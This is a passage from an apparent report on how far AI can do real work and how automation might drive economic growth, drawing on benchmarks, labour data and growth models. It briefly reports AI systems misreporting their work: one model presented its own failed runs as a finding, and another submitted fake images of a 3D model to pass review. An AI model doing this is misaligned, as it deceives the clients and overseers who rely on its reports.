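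A tenfold rise in the horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

These horizons also cover only work whose answers a computer can check. METR tried tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. AI also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

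Epoch AI ran a trial closer to an ordinary office job. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague, and a model had to meet all of them to pass a task. In October, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82% by mid-November, but still no model had fully passed any task.

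An AI that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because the missing part may be the hardest. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who handed in that result would have to redo the experiment.

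The trial slightly understates how useful AI is because it leaves out making basic charts. Epoch AI dropped that task from the trial, and now partly automates it in its daily work, because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on its first attempt.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed through the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press.

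Some of that rise came from a better set-up, in which a second AI reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects because American export controls interrupted the test, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best score may now be higher.

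The results also suggest that time horizons are a poor guide to how well AI does work outside programming, because projects that take people longer were not consistently harder for AI. A model with a 27-hour horizon may therefore still fail at an animation that would take a person two hours to make.

### How much do people use it?

Many people use AI at work, but most don't use it often. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use it at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. The Census Bureau counts a family bakery and a large bank as one business each, which partly explains why its figure is lower than Gallup's.

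Most companies do not report a financial benefit from AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had stopped growing.

Sales have grown much faster. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. This allows a very rough estimate of how much work AI does. Workers worldwide earn roughly $60 trillion a year. If all of that $100 billion paid for work people used to do, at a tenth of what they earned, AI would have replaced about $1 trillion of labour, or less than 2% of the total.

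The estimate could be too low, because it leaves out other AI companies and because AI work may cost much less than a tenth of the human price. It could also be too high, because many customers use AI for things they would never have paid a person to do, such as planning a holiday or checking a child's homework. If AI had already taken over as much as a fifth of paid work, it would probably be obvious in the employment figures.

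### What has happened to jobs?

The clearest changes are among young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. (A job is exposed if AI could do much of the work.) In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen further since late 2022 in more exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, but the total number of workers hasn't noticeably fallen (Banque de France, *Generative AI*, 2026).

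AI could plausibly explain why exposed jobs do worse in these comparisons, but so could other things those jobs have in common. For instance, many are in software and other office work, where firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Exposure also measures what AI could do in a job, so it doesn't show whether a particular employer uses AI.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Employers also hired fewer young people in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline in youth hiring. AI could still have kept some young Canadians from getting jobs, even if the effect isn't clear in the national figures.

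Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports a Burning Glass Institute finding that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would have predicted, mostly because of reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The institute mentions AI as a possible cause, but white-collar hiring might have slowed anyway, in which case comparing with the old trend would overstate the loss. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, 1.5 million is only about 1% of American jobs.

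Call centres are a likely place for job losses because chatbots can answer many of the same questions. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that employment in the industry has fallen 5.3% since its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries as chatbots became common. But the study only compares the industry with its own past, so it can't separate the effect of chatbots from other changes, such as customers using websites more. In the Philippines, where many foreign companies have their call centres, the industry's trade association says employment at contact centres and similar firms grew by about 60,000 in 2025.

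Comparing similar firms before and after some of them adopted AI would give better evidence, but it still would not fully show how much work AI had taken over. A company might stop hiring because it expects AI to improve, or because it is spending its money on data centres. It might also give AI a third of its paperwork and keep all its staff.

### Why don't firms hand over more work?

Reliability is one of the biggest obstacles. Suppose an AI is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, and finishes half of all 27-hour tasks. It would then finish 80% of tasks that take just under nine hours. An employer who needed it to succeed 99% of the time could only give it tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

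Real work may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. The METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as that, and 41 times as long as the tasks AI could handle at Google.

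The true gap may be smaller, because Naam estimates many of the METR-style horizons from other test scores, and some employees may have asked for things that nobody could do. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, so at least some of the gap is probably real.

An unreliable worker can still be useful if its work is easy to check. But checking often takes time and skill, and firms can't yet leave it to AI. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI, the AI judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model and looking at its shape.

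AI also lacks knowledge that exists only inside firms. An experienced clerk at an insurance company might know things nobody has written down, such as which garage always overcharges or which manager needs to see a claim before it goes out. In Epoch AI's trial, the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required picking up a pattern from examples. When Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, the model still produced a cluttered chart. Firms could record more meetings and let AI read more of their files, but that raises privacy and security concerns, and employees may not want to train their replacements.

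In some jobs the law requires a licensed person, or makes someone responsible for mistakes. Utah is testing one way to relax such rules. In October 2026 the state began letting Nolla Health's AI write new prescriptions for acne without the patient seeing a doctor, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, doctors review the AI's decisions afterwards, and beyond that they check a sample each week.

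This could go quickly if patients are easy to find, so licensing doesn't always take years. But even if it succeeds, the AI would be allowed to treat only one mild condition in one state. Doctors treat thousands of conditions, and regulators would probably want longer trials for more dangerous drugs, since a wrong dose of insulin does more harm than the wrong acne cream. Other states would also have to decide whether to accept Utah's results.

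Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But most jobs also involve dealing with people or the physical world. For example, a school could automate its timetables, reports and lesson plans and still need an adult in every classroom.

### Chips and robots

The best AI is too expensive for some work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to use for many tasks. For that reason, they left government and real estate out of their test and chose fields such as chip design and finance instead.

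Failed attempts make AI more expensive than it looks. Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth about $600 on average. If every attempt by Fable 5 had cost the full $150, each project that a client would accept would have cost about $930, so hiring the freelancer would have been cheaper. At a 50% success rate, the cost per accepted project would fall to $300, so a moderate improvement in reliability could suddenly make AI the cheaper choice for many projects.

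A chip shortage could keep prices high. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, capacity would grow a hundredfold in about three years, but Epoch AI expects growth to slow. AI companies also need many of the same chips to train new models and do research.

AI needs robots to do physical work, and there are still few of them. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or roughly one for every 750 workers in the world. Most of these robots repeat a few movements, for example to weld car doors, in a place built around them. They can't do a job like clearing a table in an unfamiliar restaurant.

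Humanoid robots are meant to work in places designed for people. In 2025 the start-up Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about 11 months. This was useful work, but it was a single task in which the same kinds of parts arrived in the same place, whereas a plumber has to deal with different pipes in every house.

Self-driving cars are further along than humanoid robots. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, gave about 14 million rides in 2025. Uber's drivers and couriers complete more than 10 billion trips a year. Robotaxis and humanoids have probably spread since then, but there would have to be vastly more of them to do most physical work.

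Robots are also harder to train than chatbots. Developers could train language models on text that was already online, but nobody had collected a similar record of how it feels to fold a shirt or loosen a rusty bolt. Companies can make such data by having people control robots remotely, or by training robots in simulations. Simulations work well for walking, but less well for handling soft or slippery objects. Robots also take far longer to practice a physical repair than an AI takes to practice fixing a computer program.

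### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think obstacles like these will keep change gradual for decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Methods can improve very fast while the other two steps stay slow.

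One of their examples is a tool that a software company sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in one large hospital study it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that firms have good reasons to move slowly when mistakes can kill people.

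They also argue that slow adoption holds back AI's abilities. A self-driving car learns about rare dangers by driving on real roads, and its makers can safely put more cars on the road only as it improves. Even a brilliant AI couldn't find out how a new drug affects people over five years without waiting five years. So better AI would not by itself remove the delays.

The figures on use and jobs fit their view well. AI has improved enormously since 2025, while the share of firms reporting an effect on profits has stayed flat. But $100 billion a year is a lot of revenue for products that barely existed four years earlier, and a sixfold rise on the Remote Labor Index in under a year is fast. Their argument is also much stronger for medicine and transport than for translation or advertising, where mistakes usually do less harm and no regulator has to approve the work.

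Competition could shorten the delays too. An old insurance company might need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a new one could start with AI doing most of the work and take the old company's customers. The new company would still need a licence and money to pay claims, but it would have no old computer systems and no staff to retrain.

### AI companies don't have to wait

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the companies building AI can use it long before anyone else does. They don't have to negotiate a contract, and their engineers already know what each model does badly. If AI speeds up AI research, as METR concluded it has at Anthropic, AI can keep improving quickly even if hospitals and insurers hardly use it.

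OpenAI seems to use its own models heavily. *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026) cites the company's report that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This figure counts all the agents' work, whether or not it is useful.

A small experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a better idea of what a newer model adds. People had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment covered one task with an easily measured result, and the newer model might help much less with choosing a research direction.

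Naam's figures show that AI companies face the reliability problem too. If OpenAI's agents can be trusted with only about 12 minutes of work at a time, people have to keep checking on them. But mistakes do less harm in research than in a field like medicine, since a researcher can throw away the experiments that went wrong.

This reply weakens the claim that slow adoption will hold back AI's abilities, at least those that AI companies can develop on their own computers. It doesn't show that other firms will adopt AI sooner. If both sides are right, AI could become good enough to do most office work while the average office still uses it mainly to write emails.

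## Would automating most work bring abundance quickly?

Machines could take over most paid work without making people several times richer, because the tasks left to people would limit how much the economy could produce. Suppose AI handled the design, permits and orders for materials for new houses at no cost, and robots did all of the building except the wiring. The number of electricians would then limit the number of new houses. Economists call tasks like the wiring weak links. They disagree about how long such bottlenecks would last, and therefore about how soon automation would bring abundance.

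### How much could output rise?

The bottleneck formula gives an upper limit on output if its two inputs are groups of tasks instead of labour and capital. Let s be the share of today's costs that goes to tasks people would still do, and suppose machines do everything else for free. The term for the free tasks then shrinks to zero, and output can rise to at most s^(1/ρ) times its present level. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so if the remaining tasks account for a tenth of today's costs, output can rise at most tenfold.

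When ρ is −1, the formula is a harmonic mean, as Benjamin Jones (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, which uses a similar formula for research. The harmonic mean also gives the average speed of a journey. If a trip had ten one-hour stretches and nine became instant, it would still take an hour, so the average speed would rise only tenfold. With a lower elasticity, the remaining stretch would matter even more.

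The tenfold limit assumes that people stay in their current jobs, but automation would free nine-tenths of them. If those workers all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, each task would have ten times as many workers, and output could rise a hundredfold. The table gives the limits, as multiples of today's output, for two elasticities.

| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move |
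| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| A fifth | 2 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| A tenth | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| A twentieth | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

A tenfold rise in output would be abundance if most people shared in it, so weak links don't rule abundance out, even if people keep a tenth of the work forever. But automating half of all tasks, which only just counts as mass automation, would raise output at most fourfold and perhaps by only a third. These figures leave out the cost of the machines, so the true gains would be smaller. Mass automation could therefore come well before abundance, and the gap would depend on how quickly machines took over the remaining tasks and how easily workers changed jobs.

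Automating only office work would fall far short of abundance. About two-thirds of American output goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work. If AI did all of that work for free, output would rise by about 19%, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. If the office workers then moved into physical jobs and doubled the workforce there, with no new machines or buildings, the total rise would be about 48%, but many of them would need years of retraining.

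A 19% gain over ten years would add less than two percentage points to annual growth. American growth would then be about 4%, close to the baseline Moll and Imas suggest. Office workers would have lost their old jobs in one of the largest upheavals in economic history, but the average person would still be far from several times richer.

Unlimited free software would add even less, raising output by less than 1% at the same elasticity, because software is about 2% of the American economy. But people expect so much from AI mainly because better software could let machines do new tasks, such as driving a lorry or running a laboratory, and this calculation leaves that out. Including it requires a model of how tasks pass from people to machines over time.

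### How Jones and Tonetti model automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose the cheaper one. A firm switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. Output grows afterwards because machines improve faster than people. For example, a supermarket might save nothing in the year it replaces its cashiers with self-checkout tills. Ten years later the tills cost much less, while a cashier would still scan groceries at about the same speed.

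To set the pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over in the past. Nobody had collected this data, so they had ChatGPT list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how much of each one machines had taken over in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

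The 81% includes tasks such as threshing grain, which hardly anyone in America is now paid to do by hand. Mass automation, as defined here, would mean that machines also took over most of the other 19%, which hasn't happened yet. Workers still earn 58% of all income from those remaining tasks, because people pay most for whatever is scarce.

Since 1950, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, they would need 41 years to take over half of the tasks people do today. At the computer industry's pace of 4.2% a year, they would need 17 years.

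In this model, the speed of growth depends largely on the speed of automation. With an elasticity of 0.3, halving the number of tasks done by humans multiplies output by about 2.7, provided the split of income between workers and owners of capital stays steady. Spread over 41 years, that is growth of about 2.4% a year, which is close to normal. Over ten years it is about 10% a year, and over five years about 22%. Two economists could therefore agree on every number in the bottleneck formula and still expect very different growth rates, because one thinks robots will be able to wire houses in 2030 and the other thinks 2060.

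### Why the acceleration is slow

The model also has a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of that output funds research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. But ideas get harder to find, and the tasks still done by humans hold back both production and research.

In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti measure how strong the loop is. If machines improve at the pace they have in private business as a whole, a 1% rise in output eventually leads to a further rise of about 0.95%. Each rise is slightly smaller than the one before, so growth speeds up without exploding. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the further rise is about 2%, and growth explodes because each rise is larger than the one before.

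Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the slides of a May 2026 talk, gives newer numbers. In the scenario that continues past trends, growth in income per person starts at 2% a year and takes more than half a century to reach 3%. The average American is only 4% richer by 2040, and 15% richer by 2060, than if growth had stayed at 2%. Counting the ordinary 2% growth as well, income per person is about 2.5 times its 2020 level in 2060 and 4.5 times around 2080. Abundance does arrive eventually in this scenario, but mostly through ordinary growth.

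The other scenario is "Moore's Law Everywhere", named after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth starts at 4.7% and reaches 13% by 2040, when income per person is almost five times its 2020 level. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks can only ever be done by people. But a shortage of something missing from the model, such as energy or land, would slow growth before then.

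The simulation begins in 2020, but American incomes have not kept growing at close to 4.7% a year since then, so its dates are better read as years after income growth departs from its past trend. If that happened in 2027, average income would be high enough for abundance by the mid-2040s. That is fast by historical standards, but it would leave plenty of time for someone to gain a decisive advantage first.

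Jones and Tonetti also tried versions in which people always keep 3% of the tasks. In the scenario based on past trends, this makes almost no visible difference for the first 75 years. So unless automation moves much faster than it has before, when abundance arrives depends little on whether machines can ever do the last few tasks.

### How firm are the numbers?

The figures have changed a lot between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5. In their main scenario, which continued past trends, incomes were 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than they would otherwise have been. When they also assumed that AI made research 25% more productive, the 2040 gain rose to 22%. In March they lowered the elasticity to 0.3, added the computer-industry scenario, and cut the 2060 gain in the main scenario to 13%. In their May slides, they raised that gain to 15% and their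 estimate of 2040 growth in the fast scenario from just under 10% to 13%.

A later draft uses an elasticity of 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's critical blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). These changes have barely affected the slow scenario, but the formula's estimate of the gain from free cognitive work has fallen from 50% with the January elasticity to 19% with the March one and 11% with the latest. The economy didn't change that much in six months, so none of these figures deserves much confidence.

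Jones and Tonetti's results also depend on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, which they acknowledged in January were the key weak link. They estimate that machines in private business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If ChatGPT's estimates are twice the true pace of automation, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Their best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. A modern chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. If computers could easily replace everything else, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them as prices fell. Instead, firms soon had enough computing power and ran short of other things.

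This is good evidence about computers that needed people to tell them what to do. Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, which computers do very quickly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. An AI system that could make that decision would remove a weak link that faster chips left in place. We therefore can't assume that the economy will respond to AI as it did to cheaper computing.

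### Models with faster growth

In other models, AI can replace people completely within a few decades. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and owners can make as many copies as their computing power allows. Across many simulations with different inputs, Agent World grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World.

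A few extreme runs pull that average up. The median difference is 2.6 points, which would make Agent World about 1.7 times as large as Tool World after 20 years. The average Agent World is about 3.6 times as large, because in some runs it grows thousands of times larger or more. If Tool World grew 2% a year, the median difference would bring Agent World to about 2.5 times today's output by 2045. So a typical run does not reach abundance within 20 years, even when AI can replace anyone.

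Much of the spread comes from computing power. The most important inputs are how many AI workers a given amount of it can run and how much of its income the economy invests in more. When AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World grows at least 25 points faster than Tool World by 2045. But in about 2% of runs Tool World grows faster, because the agents are inefficient and chips are scarce. Sytsma assumes that AI is safe and that the transition has no major costs, so he treats the results as an upper bound.

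Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects computing power to growth in more detail. In this model, investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which let AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, some of which the economy can invest in more chips. The model also includes the cost of expanding quickly, since a country that tripled its number of chip plants in a year would pay far more for each one. Users can change the assumptions and see how output changes. Jones and Tonetti list it among the models in which AI could cause explosive growth.

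These models differ from the slow scenario mainly in how quickly they assume AI removes the need for people. Jones and Tonetti estimate the pace from 70 years of automation by tractors, typewriters and computers. Sytsma's Agent World has no tasks that only people can do, and in GATE the pace depends on how much computing power people build. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, but only if automation advances fast enough.

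A March 2026 blog post, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links exist but expects that most of them will no longer be human from around 2030, when general-purpose robots arrive. The elasticity would then no longer matter, and the world economy could be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040.

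A shortage of electricity limits output just as a shortage of electricians does. But robots could build power stations, whereas nobody can double the number of experienced electricians in a year. Once machines can produce whatever is scarce, growth depends mostly on how fast they can build more machines.

The 2030 date is much less convincing. Bayesian Investor bases it partly on METR's time horizons and assumes that the same trend will hold for physical work. But on the Remote Labor Index, time horizons were a poor guide to AI's success even at other kinds of computer work. Robots also have to become cheap and numerous, not just capable.

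The low forecasts are also out of date. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu combined estimates of how many tasks AI could affect with estimates of how much money it would save on each one. He concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points. Both estimates are based on the AI of 2024, before agents could do a day's worth of programming, so they are little help in predicting what would happen if AI took over most work.

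Weak links could also slow the benefits of AI without slowing the harm. In an essay with the same title as his talk, Jones (2026) points out that damaging a single link can do great harm. To make everyone richer, AI has to improve almost every part of the economy, but an attacker may need only one weakness in the financial system. A state that could switch off its rivals' banks and power grids would have a large advantage over them, even if its own economy was growing at 3% a year.

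### When growth is not abundance

A booming economy might not bring most people abundance, and they could also become much better off without a boom. GDP counts what people pay for, so it can miss some of the most valuable benefits AI might bring. If a cheap pill prevented dementia, families would stop paying for years of care and GDP might fall, although almost everyone would welcome the change. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that gains in health could matter more than gains in output. If so, abundance might be closer than growth figures indicate.

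The opposite problem arises if the income goes to the owners of machines. Suppose output grows tenfold while workers' share of it falls from 60% to 5%. Total wages would then fall by a sixth, and people who lived only on wages would be poorer on average.

Wages need not fall when workers' share of output does. If output quadrupled and workers' share halved, total wages would double. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy, wages are highest at a particular workers' share, which depends on the amount of capital per worker. As automation lowers the share, wages rise until the share reaches that level, then fall.

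The same thing can happen within a single job. Jones points out that there are more radiologists now than in 2016 and they earn more, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that year that hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and automating most of a job can make the person who does the rest more valuable. But if AI can do every part, as it may for Uber drivers, pay goes down. Mass automation could raise wages for years and then push them down as the last human tasks disappear.

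In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better with data and eventually take over every task, even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. In the long run, production relies entirely on capital. If the real economy followed that path, most people could live well only if they owned some of the capital or a government shared the proceeds.

Sharing would be cheap in a large enough economy. If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it could give everyone today's average income, and 40% could give them four times that. Governments in many rich countries already collect around a third of output or more in taxes, but they mostly help their own citizens. If a few American and Chinese companies owned the machines, a bus driver in Lima would depend on foreigners' generosity, or on Peru's ability to sell something foreigners still wanted.

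Some goods stay scarce however much the economy grows. Robots could build flats cheaply, but they can't create more land in the centre of Lima. If everyone's income rose tenfold, people would bid against each other for the best locations, and much of the extra money would go to landowners. Taller buildings and faster trains would help where planning laws allowed them. Status is even harder to supply because it depends on ranking above other people. People might feel no richer, but they could still have good homes, medical care and free time, which is enough to count as abundance in this report.

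A fast-growing economy might also consume little of what it produces. When a new factory pays for itself within a year, its owners have a strong reason to build another instead of spending the profit. If output tripled but the share consumed fell from 80% to 40%, people would consume only 1.5 times as much as before. Such heavy reinvestment would delay abundance rather than prevent it, since the new factories could make consumer goods later.

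Military spending could have the same effect without leaving anything useful behind. At its peak, American spending on the Second World War took almost 40% of the country's output. If two rival powers automated their economies and each feared the other was close to a decisive advantage, both might put most of the new output into weapons, chips and robot factories. Ordinary people might then see little of the gain until the contest ended, even with machines doing most of the work and the economy growing faster than ever.

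## How fast could a fully automated physical economy grow?

Once robots can build factories, power stations and more robots, a shortage of workers no longer limits what an economy can make. The economy can put part of each year's output into new machines, which raise output the following year. Researchers call this accelerating growth an industrial explosion. Its speed affects the time between machines taking over most paid work and most people becoming several times richer.

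### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear phones or other sensors so that it can watch and advise them as they work and find better ways to run the whole factory. In the second, robots replace the workers. The factories together need to be able to make everything required to build more factories, but no single robot has to be able to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things on an atomic scale. Davidson and Hadshar expect small machines to multiply faster than large ones, as bacteria multiply faster than animals.

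They guess that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold. Better instructions would double what each worker produces, better management would triple what firms produce, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. If so, most people could have abundance while humans still did most of the physical work.

That guess is probably too high. Most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, so there aren't enough office workers to double the manual workforce. The extra labour would also need machines to work with. In the bottleneck formula, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, four times as much labour multiplies output by only 1.8 if the stock of machines stays the same. If better management then tripled output, the total increase would be about 5.4-fold, which is still very large.

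### Why industry would lag behind software

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the software one because physical work is harder to automate. It is more varied than AI research, there is much less data on how people do it, and it runs into problems that don't arise on a computer.

They also expect it to be slower at first. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They think robot technology takes between one and four years to double in efficiency. Goldman Sachs estimates that robot costs have recently fallen by 40% a year, near the fast end of that range, but it had earlier forecast falls of only 15–20%.

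Robots also take longer to copy than AI systems. A company that trains a powerful AI system can run millions of copies straight away, but it would need years to make millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

Still, the industrial feedback loop may be more dependable than the software one. Davidson and William MacAskill discuss why in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* One difference is that robots could keep multiplying without new inventions, whereas AI software on a fixed stock of chips improves only if people or AIs keep having new ideas.

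### How quickly could machines copy themselves?

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how much faster it could double if AI could do all the work. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. Had they invested all of it in more buildings and machines, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. AI could shorten this by running factories day and night and managing them better.

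Their other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Someone would also have to build the factories that make the robots, which takes longer. Both methods give an estimate of roughly a year.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026). He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much ore, coal and electricity go into a dollar's worth of steel. Companion tables show which machines and buildings each industry owns. Binder took out the workers and added the cost of the robots and computers that would replace them.

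If the economy made only one good, its fastest possible growth rate would be:

g = (1 − a − d) / k

Here a is the amount of the good that the economy uses up to make one more dollar's worth, d is the amount that replaces worn-out machines, and k is the value of the machines needed to produce a dollar's worth a year. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and k is 0.6, each dollar of output leaves 40 cents for new machines, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 67% a year and doubles in just over a year.

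Binder did this for 398 industries at once. He looked for the highest growth rate that all of them could share, and the mix of industries that would allow it. That mix has far more machinery, metals and construction than today's economy, and far fewer consumer goods and services.

Binder found that an economy that reinvested everything could double in about 1.2 years if its factories ran as hard as in a national emergency, or in about nine months if they ran nonstop. These figures allow for scarcer raw materials and the time needed to construct buildings. The cost of robots matters little, because at the $30,000 each that Binder assumes, a robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would earn back its price in six weeks.

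Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would also be pointless without people to work in them. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists rapid growth of an AI workforce as one of three possible causes of explosive growth. The others are increasing returns to scale, which a workforce that can keep growing could restore, and a burst of output from automating many tasks in a short time. Binder's result requires only the rapid growth of the AI workforce.

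The two teams' agreement on about a year is weaker evidence than it looks, because their work was not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method they use, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series.

### Getting there from today's economy

The American economy couldn't grow this fast straight away, because it has plenty of restaurants but too few machine-tool makers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder modelled how this mix of industries could change. In his model, a planner decides how much each industry produces and invests, but must keep consumption at today's level.

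Machinery and metal production could double within months, because America makes little of either compared with what a boom would require. Energy production would be the slowest essential industry to double, because it is already large and power stations are expensive. Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. He found that energy production could double within about four years of full automation, but not within two, even if the economy reinvested everything beyond current consumption. The second doubling would take roughly half as long as the first.

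If people consumed half of the output and new equipment took six months on average to come into use, the economy would take 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output would not speed up growth, because there is a limit to how fast the factories that make machines can expand.

The early years might not feel like abundance. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. More people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Someone who lost an office job to AI could find that a new kitchen cost more than before, although the economy was growing faster than ever.

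### Permits

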